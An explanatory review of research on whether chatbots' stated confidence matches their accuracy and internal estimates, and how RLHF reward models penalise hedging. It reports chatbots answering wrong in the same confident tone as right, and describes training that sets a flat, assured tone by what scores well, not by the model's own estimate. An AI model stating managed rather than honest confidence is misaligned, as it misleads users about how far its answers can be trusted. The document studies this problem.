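# Whether users can tell when an AI system's stated confidence is managed rather than calibrated, and what that does to trust

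## What it means for stated confidence to be calibrated or managed

Each answer from a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini carries some signal of how sure the system is, whether it is a percentage, a phrase like "I think", or a firm tone. This signal matters because people often ask about things they cannot easily check. Computer scientists and psychologists have spent several years measuring whether such signals match how often the systems are right, and whether people notice when they do not. Far fewer have asked whether people can tell when something other than the system's own estimate has shaped the signal, such as training that rewards agreeable answers or a company's worry about liability.

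Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened. It could reply, "The Suez Canal opened in 1869." It could add a hedge, a phrase that signals doubt, and say, "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1869." Or it could give a number, as in "1869. I'm 70% sure." The canal did open in 1869, so all three replies are right, but none reveals where its confidence came from. The user can't tell whether the first reply's flat tone reflects knowledge or is simply how the system writes everything. The hedge signals doubt but not how much. Only the 70% can be tested, and one answer isn't enough to test it, because 70% confidence is compatible with being right or wrong. The test requires collecting many answers given at 70% and counting how many were right.

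### Four quantities and how they match

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. *Internal confidence* is the probability, which researchers can read from the model itself, that an answer is right. *Stated confidence* is how sure the system says or implies it is. How sure it sounds to a reader may differ from all three.

Researchers measure a model's internal confidence in more than one way. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. In their example, the model assigns 0.46 to option C, while a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95. The right answer is A. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked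 the model the same question 20 more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the original. If the original answer is 1869 and eight of the 20 new answers give a different year, internal confidence in 1869 is 0.6. This method measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time scores as fully confident.

Stated confidence is *calibrated* when it matches accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers a system gives with 70% confidence are right. Formally, P(right | confidence = p) = p for every level p. A system is overconfident if it states more confidence than its accuracy warrants, and underconfident if it states less. Stated confidence is *faithful* when it matches the system's internal confidence, though it can still be miscalibrated. Users can misinterpret stated confidence even when it is both calibrated and faithful.

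Yona, Aharoni and Geva turned faithfulness into a score:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Each claim in a reply is scored on how closely its decisiveness matches the model's internal confidence, and the scores are averaged. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to the claim from its wording alone. If the model's internal confidence in the answer 1869 is 0.6, a flat reply, with decisiveness near 1, scores about 0.6, and a hedge that readers take to mean 60% scores 1. Hedging a claim the model is certain of also lowers the score. A model that answers everything flatly still averages 0.5 across evenly spread levels of internal confidence, so 0.5 is a poor score.

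### Managed confidence

People routinely adjust how much confidence they express. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the linguistic research on this. Speakers strengthen claims to persuade. They hedge to be polite, especially with a boss or a teacher, and to protect themselves, since a firm statement that turns out wrong invites more scrutiny than a soft one. Listeners allow for this by considering how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the claim sounds. Chatbot users have less to go on because they see the response but not the process or purpose behind it.

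Stated confidence is *managed* when it is set by something other than the system's own estimate of being right, such as approval, persuasion, liability or a house style. This does not imply that the system is scheming, since a training process or a style guide can manage its confidence. At least one developer has written a rule against this. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", and classes deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as "epistemic cowardice". Whether the models follow these norms is a separate question.

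Managed confidence is easy to confuse with miscalibration. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 0.9 across a set of history questions, states 90%, and gets 60% of them right. It is badly overconfident, but its stated confidence isn't managed, because it reported its own estimate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can remove. Now suppose a company has its assistant attach "80% sure" to every answer because the phrase sounds both competent and modest, and the assistant happens to get 80% of that month's questions right. Its stated confidence is calibrated that month even though it is managed. When users start asking harder questions, the assistant will still say "80% sure" but get fewer answers right.

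Some cases fall between calibrated and managed confidence. A developer might find that answers with an internal confidence of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, and have the system state 70%. The stated confidence then differs from the model's internal confidence but is closer to its actual accuracy. It seems more sensible to count this as correction than as management, because the change is based on how often the answers are right, not on what users like to hear.

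The two faults also call for different evidence. Anyone with a long enough record of answers and outcomes can check calibration. That record can't establish whether confidence is managed, because management is a claim about causes. An investigator has to compare stated with internal confidence, or change something that should make no difference, such as which answer the user seems to hope for, and see whether the stated confidence changes. Even a measured gap between stated and internal confidence isn't evidence of a purpose. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that a model may learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, without drawing on its internal state. That is managed confidence in the broad sense, although nobody was trying to please or persuade anyone. So a user may notice that a chatbot's confidence is wrong without suspecting that it was shaped for a purpose, or suspect a purpose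 without noticing that the confidence is wrong.

### Calibration error and discrimination

Two numbers do most of the work in this literature, and Steyvers and colleagues use both. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving bigger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

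Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the group's average confidence and accₘ is the share of its answers that are right. A score of zero is perfect. Because the formula uses absolute differences, overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the score.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a right answer, picked at random, has higher confidence than a wrong one:

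AUC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all right–wrong pairs

A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a system gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 90% group and zero in the 60% group, so ECE = ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. For AUC, the twelve right answers and eight wrong ones make 96 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 24 of them (six right at 90%, four wrong at 60%) and lower confidence in another 24. The other 48 are ties, which count half. AUC is therefore (24 + 24) / 96 = 0.5, because an answer at 90% is no more likely to be right than one at 60%. The formula as Steyvers and colleagues print it counts ties as zero and would give 0.25 here, wrongly suggesting that the system does worse than chance.

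A different system could have the same ECE and be far more useful. Suppose its honest confidence figures are 80% for ten answers, eight of them right, and 40% for ten others, four of them right. Someone then adds 15 points to every figure.

| Confidence stated for twenty answers | Right answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 60% | 12 of 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ten at 90%, ten at 60% | 6 and 6 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
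| Ten at 80%, ten at 40% | 8 and 4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Ten at 95%, ten at 55% | 8 and 4 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

All four systems are right 12 times out of 20. The 15-point inflation spoils calibration but keeps the ranking of the answers, so a user who knew about it could subtract 15 points to recover the calibrated figures. The 90% and 60% labels are unrelated to correctness, so a user who knew this could only read both as 60%, which amounts to ignoring them. Confidence can be managed in either way, and ECE is 0.15 in both cases.

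A system that says it is 60% confident every time is the standard warning against relying on calibration alone, and Yona, Geva and Matias use the same example. Similarly, if a model hedges every answer equally, its hedging may match its average error rate but "provides no signal" about any particular answer.

Users can reverse a shift in stated confidence only within limits. If a system adds 30 points to both 80% and 95%, both are capped at 100% and users can no longer tell them apart. Verbal statements lose such distinctions at even lower confidence levels if "I'm sure" has to cover everything above 70%. Users must also know the size of the shift and have reason to think it is the same across topics.

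A model with a respectable AUC of 0.71 still can't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, a well-calibrated model with that score got 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it had to discard 52% of its right ones. With an AUC of 0.85, it still had to discard about 28%. Even if a model reported its confidence perfectly faithfully, users would therefore face many doubtful cases. Real chatbots vary widely on both measures.

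### What a hedge amounts to

Both measures need numbers, but hedges are expressed in words. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) gathered 20 studies in which people put numbers on 52 expressions of probability. For most expressions, the averages were fairly steady across groups of people, but "possible" had distinctly different meanings for different people.

Ulmer and colleagues give the range for "possible" as 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, but their figures combine how people read the word with how they use it. The range is narrower for readers alone. van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, report a median of 38.5% from Mosteller and Youtz and a span of 17% to 60%. Even that median describes few readers well, because some put the word near zero and others near 50%. A theory that van Tiel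 and colleagues discuss may explain the split. It holds that "it is possible" is literally true of anything with a probability above zero. A listener who takes the phrase literally hears "not ruled out", while one who assumes the speaker would have said "unlikely" if that were meant hears something closer to even odds.

Steady averages can also hide wide disagreement between individuals. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found that laypeople took "rare" to mean 10% on average, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 80%. Experts disagree too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, perhaps because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche counts as high. Some organisations set official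 definitions, but these differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO.

Chatbots and people also attach different numbers to the same words. When Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 language models put numbers on eleven such expressions, the models kept the human ordering but averaged about 51 for "possible", against a human average of about 37. If a model writes "possible" for a coin flip, people will on average take it to mean a lower probability than the model's own number, even if nobody has managed its stated confidence. Percentages are better but still inexact. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people use and interpret round numbers as approximations, so "70% sure" means something like "about 70%".

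A hedge like "I'm not sure, but" doesn't specify a probability, so Yona, Aharoni and Geva define decisiveness by what a reader would conclude. The stated confidence of a hedge therefore has to be an average over readers, and some users will interpret it differently. The vagueness also helps anyone who wants to avoid blame, because no outcome can show that "It's possible" was wrong.

### Trust and reliance

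Users can recognize that a reply sounds confident without believing it is correct. In an experiment from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read an AI system's reply to an instruction to place a puzzle piece, then rated how confident the reply seemed and how likely it was to be correct, each out of 100. A generic reply averaged 85.5 for confidence and 77.6 for correctness. Among participants who could see the puzzle board, the average for confidence was similar, at 83.3, but the average for correctness was only 53.7.

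*Trust* is what a person believes about a system or intends to do with it, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is whether the person follows, checks or rejects an answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice. Both terms apply to individual answers. A user could correctly believe that the system in the worked example is right 60% of the time, but follow every answer stated with 90% confidence and reject every answer stated with 60%. That user's overall trust would be accurate, but they would still follow four wrong answers and reject six right ones.

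People's trust in an AI system and their reliance on it can also differ for more ordinary reasons. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) notes that workload, the risks of the task and people's confidence in their own judgement all affect reliance (XAI is short for explainable AI). In *Why not both?* (2023), on the trials where participants changed their prediction after seeing the model's, their trust scores rose by 5.51% and their reliance scores by 33.11%. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who distrusted AI answers but used them heavily, because the AI was always available and never judged them. The students trusted human teaching staff more but avoided asking them. Eight interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, but a student who found out that a chatbot's confidence was managed might well trust it less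 and still use it when nobody else was available to ask.

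## How well chatbots' words and numbers of confidence match their accuracy

Most people never ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they can judge its confidence only by the wording and tone of its answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots under roughly these conditions in the summer of 2026. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. The five criteria were factuality, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency, which includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty.

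The chatbots were reliably accurate on many questions, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But some presented old facts as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek answered that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. On 4 August, Gemini put small-boat arrivals in the first half of 2026 at 12,210. It had subtracted July's arrivals from the total up to 1 August, so its figure wrongly included arrivals on 1 August.

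Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the main problem was that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. If so, tone doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones (its AUC is 0.5), however accurate the chatbot is.

Asking the same questions every day also gives a rough measure of the chatbots' internal confidence. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Yona, Aharoni and Geva measured internal confidence in a similar way, and by their standard a chatbot that alternates between two years should sound unsure of both. The comparison is loose, because a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages on different days. DeepSeek's mistake about the prime minister may be different. A model whose information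 ends before July 2026 could name Starmer every time with high internal confidence, and its firm tone would then match that confidence even though the answer was wrong. Neither error is evidence that anyone shaped the tone for a purpose.

In May 2026, the start-up Forum AI said that the most professional-looking chatbot answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The company had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. If the finding is right, readers who judged accuracy by polish would do worse than chance. But Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and polished answers may contain more errors simply because they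 make more claims.

### When the model gives a number

Developers rarely publish calibration scores for their own models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as an illustration rather than a full survey. None of the reports included calibration, though all gave results on dozens of tests. Most of those tests already mark answers right or wrong, so the developers would only have needed to record a confidence figure for each answer.

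Outside researchers have filled part of the gap. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Their main measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

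Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. The small, cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst of the 15, although it was among the newest. Five models did worse than the honest guesser, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues take as a sign of poor calibration. That doesn't quite follow, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy and discrimination. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21. Flash-Lite's score does show poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated system can't average more than 0.25. It stated confidence either near 25% or between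 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial and book questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. By the same arithmetic, it would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. It actually scored 0.103, which means it gave its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did too, and it was underconfident on all four kinds of question. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though a single person is a weak baseline. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did slightly worse at high effort, scoring 0.121.

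These are the most encouraging figures in this literature, but they come from unusual conditions. The models had four options and were asked directly for a probability, which few users do. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also warn that the numbers may partly reflect how a model follows the prompt rather than its uncertainty. A good Brier score is therefore evidence about accuracy and calibration, but it can't establish whether the stated confidence reflects the model's uncertainty. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes slightly closer to testing this. When models judged other texts, the verdicts of newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their stated confidence better than those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a model's verdict and its stated confidence can agree and both be wrong.

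### Before and after a task

People are overconfident too, so it helps to compare them with chatbots on the same tasks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did this in a 2025 study in *Memory & Cognition*. Bittel reports for the university in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that the tasks were answering trivia questions, predicting the results of American football games and Academy Awards, and playing a game of identifying hand-drawn sketches. People and four chatbots estimated how well they would do before the task and how well they had done after it.

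Both people and chatbots expected to do better than they did. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates. The lead author, Trent Cash, gave the example of someone who predicts 18 right answers, gets 15 and then estimates 16. The chatbots did not adjust and tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. On average, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did. The Sonnet model was generally less overconfident than the others.

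The researchers collected the data over two years, on successive versions of the chatbots, so the pattern was not a fault of a single release. All of those versions are now old. The study also measured how well the chatbots judged their total scores, which is different from confidence in a single answer. A model could be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones and still misjudge its total. The Gemini result came from a task at which that model was exceptionally bad.

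Cash's co-author Danny Oppenheimer thought chatbots would do much better on facts they could look up, such as the population of London. The answers to Full Fact's questions about asylum payments and small boats could also be looked up, but chatbots sometimes got them wrong a year later.

### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A model's hedges might be useful even if readers misinterpret them at first. If "fairly certain" always went with 80% accuracy, for example, a user could learn this. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (May 2025), Liu, Zong and colleagues tested whether models use such phrases this consistently. They used seven models, including GPT-4o, and seven sets of questions on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and law. They prompted each model to express its confidence in words, calculated how often the answers containing each phrase were right,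 and checked whether that figure held for new questions.

The figure held fairly well within the same set of questions, with an average calibration error of 0.08. When they applied it to a different set, the error rose to 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 from asking the models for percentages. GPT-4o's phrases carried over better than most, with an error of 0.09 within a set and 0.12 across sets, but its percentages did better, with an error of 0.08.

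The accuracy behind a given phrase varied across question sets by about 23% of its average, so a phrase that was right 70% of the time overall would typically swing 16 points in either direction. A phrase tended to be right more often on sets where the model did well and less often where it did badly. If its meaning were fixed, the model would use it less on hard questions but be right just as often when it did. Instead, "fairly certain" seems to mean something more like "fairly certain, for this sort of question", and a user can't see how good the model is at that sort of question. The order of the phrases also varied, with an average correlation of only 0.21 between their rankings on different sets, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

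The same phrase can reflect different levels of a model's internal confidence, so errors in that internal confidence may not fully explain why the phrases fail to match accuracy. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated internal confidence from repeated sampling, as Yona, Aharoni and Geva had, rather than from the share of right answers. They then measured how far the model's internal confidence in each new sentence was from the usual level for the phrase it used. For GPT-5, the average distance was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets.

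Gemini 3.1 Pro appears far more consistent, at 0.08 and 0.12, but this may be partly because its different hedges reflected similar levels of internal confidence, which varied by only about 8% of the average within a dataset. A model whose phrases all mean nearly the same thing will be consistent, just as a system that always states 60% confidence can be calibrated if it is right 60% of the time.

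Most of the models kept their phrases in a fairly stable order, with correlations of 0.68 or more, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, was an exception and stayed at about 0.78. For most models, a user may learn something from whether an answer contains a hedge, but much less from whether the hedge is "probably" or "I think".

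### Hedging by default and on request

In both of these experiments, the prompt invited the models to express doubt. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared models' answers with and without such an invitation. They had online workers rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. They then asked a range of models factual questions in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to hedge when unsure, and with a request for a numerical confidence.

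The table gives results from September 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. The ECE figures exclude refusals, while the AUC figures count them as zero confidence.

| Model | ECE: plain question | ECE: instruction to hedge | ECE: number | AUC: plain question | AUC: instruction to hedge | AUC: number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
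| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

When GPT-5 was asked a plain question, as ordinary users would ask it, its wording did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Telling it to hedge barely helped, but its numerical confidence was informative. Claude Sonnet 4's numbers were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but telling it to hedge cut the calibration error of its wording by almost two thirds and raised the AUC to 0.82. Cash advises users to ask a chatbot how confident it is and to distrust the answer if it reports low confidence. On these questions, that advice would have been fair for GPT-5 but poor for Claude Sonnet 4.

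The Claude result also indicates that the default tone is managed, in the broad sense. Adding one instruction drew out information about likely errors that the plain answers mostly lacked, so something other than the model's estimate of being right was setting the plain tone. This could just be a habit of writing in flat statements, and the experiment can't show why the habit arose.

The scores for wording depend on what each hedge is taken to mean. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings and kept 12,762 as valid, partly by discarding those too far from the average of the most careful workers. This removed careless ratings but also some real disagreement, so actual users would probably find the hedges less informative than the table suggests.

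### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Users shouldn't have to know the right instruction, so several groups have tried to train better hedging into the model. One method is Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduced in October 2025. The model's own answers provide the training material, and nobody needs to know which of them are right. Applied to the Suez Canal question, it works like this:

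1. The model answers the question ten times. Suppose six answers give 1869, two give 1867 and two give 1871.
2. A second model checks each answer against the other nine. An answer of 1869 has five others that agree with it, so its confidence is 5/9, or 0.56. An answer of 1867 has only one, which makes 0.11.
3. A fixed table, drawn from research on how people understand such words, converts each confidence into a hedge. Anything above 0.55 and up to 0.70 becomes "likely", and anything above 0.10 and up to 0.20 becomes "almost impossible".
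4. Another model works the hedge into the sentence, as in "It is likely that the canal opened in 1869." In a cheaper version, a stock phrase such as "It is likely" goes at the end.
5. The researchers repeat this for thousands of questions and train the original model on all the hedged answers.

The minority answers stay in the training set because a model trained only on the most common answer would learn to change its answers as well as its wording. The model is meant to keep giving 1869 about six times in ten, while learning which hedge belongs with each answer. After training, it adds the hedge in a single reply, without sampling ten answers.

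Eikema and colleagues tried this on three small open models with 5,654 questions about fairly obscure facts. On the faithfulness score, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to internal confidence, the largest model, OLMo2 13B, rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Prompting it to express uncertainty had raised the score only to 0.58. The gains carried over to two other sets of questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. On a single processor, preparing the data took 15 hours and training a model took about two and a half. It is still unknown whether the method works as well on long answers or on the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

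Some of the results read oddly. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. This tells the user that the answer is probably wrong, but a person would more naturally say "I don't know". The table of hedges also introduces a small error, because it uses "possible" for confidence above 0.40 and up to 0.55, while readers on average take the word to mean a little under 40%.

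More seriously, the method can't correct a consistent mistake. If the model had given 1859 all ten times, training would teach it to say that the canal certainly opened in 1859. That certainty would faithfully reflect the model's consistent answers but mislead the user. Eikema and colleagues say explicitly that their method deals with communication and leaves correctness to the model's earlier training.

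Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in a similar way, using agreement among ten sampled answers to guide how strongly it should hedge, and scored the results against accuracy. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the calibration error of its plain answers fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and the AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On the harder SimpleQA, the error only fell from 0.78 to 0.76. Some of the remaining error came from using agreement as the guide. Confidence computed directly from agreement had an error of 0.49, so even a model whose hedging perfectly matched its own consistency would have been badly overconfident on those questions.

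Users also cannot tell from an answer whether a chatbot has had this kind of training. "It is likely that the canal opened in 1869" reads the same whether the hedge is based on ten sampled answers or on a style guide that prescribes a modest tone.

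## How training on human approval changes the confidence a model states

Claude Sonnet 4's answers gave little sign of which were wrong until Tao and colleagues told the model to hedge. A likely reason is that developers train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, because a model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can reward a model for sounding sure whether or not it has good reason to be.

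### From comparisons to a tone

In RLHF, people first read pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Reward models commonly use a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

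P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Suppose two replies both say that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, but one begins with "I'm not sure, but". If people choose the reply without the hedge 55 times in 100, the reward model learns to score it about 0.2 higher. Even with this small difference, a chatbot trained to maximise its score does best by leaving out the hedge every time, not just 55% of the time, unless something else in the training prevents this.

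How much harm this does depends on which hedged answers lose points. If hedging lowered the score of right answers and raised the score of wrong ones, the chatbot would score best by hedging when it was likely to be wrong, and its stated confidence would follow its internal confidence. If hedging lowers every answer's score by the same amount, the chatbot scores best by never hedging. Its stated confidence is then managed, because it depends on what scores well instead of on its internal confidence.

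Reward models can give higher scores to a confident tone, but they also favour right answers. On school mathematics, four recent ones scored a right answer above a wrong one between 75% and 85% of the time. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that RLHF rewards the impression of reliability, so that "truth carries no gradient". The paper draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth.

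### How reward models score an admission of doubt

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested those four reward models and a fifth, all openly available, in March 2026 for *One Bias After Another* (2026). They wrote each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". In their view, a reward model that is competent at the task should rank an unhedged right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer.

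For the bottom of that order, the table gives the percentage of wrong answers that scored higher with the admission of doubt than without it, before and after a correction.

| Reward model | School mathematics | Academic subjects | Questions with plausible wrong options | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7 → 60.2 | 2.4 → 47.1 | 8.3 → 76.0 | 10.0 → 55.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3 → 65.8 | 6.1 → 69.7 | 23.9 → 59.7 | 16.8 → 60.6 |
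| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8 → 52.1 | 2.9 → 82.9 | 6.0 → 49.6 | 10.3 → 54.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6 → 57.2 | 28.3 → 80.4 | 62.6 → 76.6 | 8.5 → 64.1 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 26.7 → 46.0 | 37.6 → 48.9 | 31.2 → 43.6 | 38.9 → 46.7 |

The model with the 0.7% figure led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. Before the correction, only AllenAI's figure was above 50%, at 62.6%.

These percentages can make the bias look bigger than it is. The two versions of an answer differ only in the hedge, so even a tiny penalty, applied consistently, would produce figures near zero. Comparing hedged right answers with unhedged wrong ones gives a better measure of the bias, and the hedge often makes the right answer lose. On average, hedging the right answer reduced the share of these comparisons it won by 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged wrong answer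 above the hedged right one nearly three times in four.

The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On academic subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged version of a right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could pick out the right answer, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. This is close to the case in which every hedge is penalized equally.

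The correction needs no retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, or vector, h. Fein and colleagues averaged the vectors of hedged answers, subtracted the average for flat ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gave them a direction, p, that stands for hedging. They then removed that component from every answer before it was scored:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

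Afterwards, the average penalty for hedging a right answer was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for all five models, and their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged version of a right answer higher 65% of the time when it could identify that answer and 34% of the time when it couldn't, which is much closer to what a user would want.

A related test gave mixed results. The researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the highest-scoring label correlated with the answer's correctness. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the label scores seem to have contained information about correctness, and the correction removed some of it.

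The study measures the incentive a chatbot would face if trained on the five reward models. It does not include training a chatbot on them, so it doesn't show what one would learn from that incentive.

### Where the dislike of doubt comes from

Evidence on what chatbots do learn is older. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. The versions without RLHF expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the RLHF versions did the reverse. A version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate good answers still leaned towards doubt, which suggests that the RLHF stage caused the change. Across nine models from 2023, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

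They then looked for the cause in an open reward model, the same DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues later included. They gave it a question about a capital city and only the opening of a reply. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and expressions of doubt such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

The human choices used to train such reward models show the same tendency, but only slightly. In four sets of training data, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also a little more common in the rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The annotators seem to have preferred answers that didn't mention confidence. Training on such choices would produce the flat, uninformative tone that GPT-5 used when it answered plain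 questions.

Readers treat a flat tone much like a confident one, though. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of an AI agent's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed neither certainty nor doubt, about as often as when it expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Training that removes a model's hedges therefore makes it sound more confident, even if it never claims to be sure.

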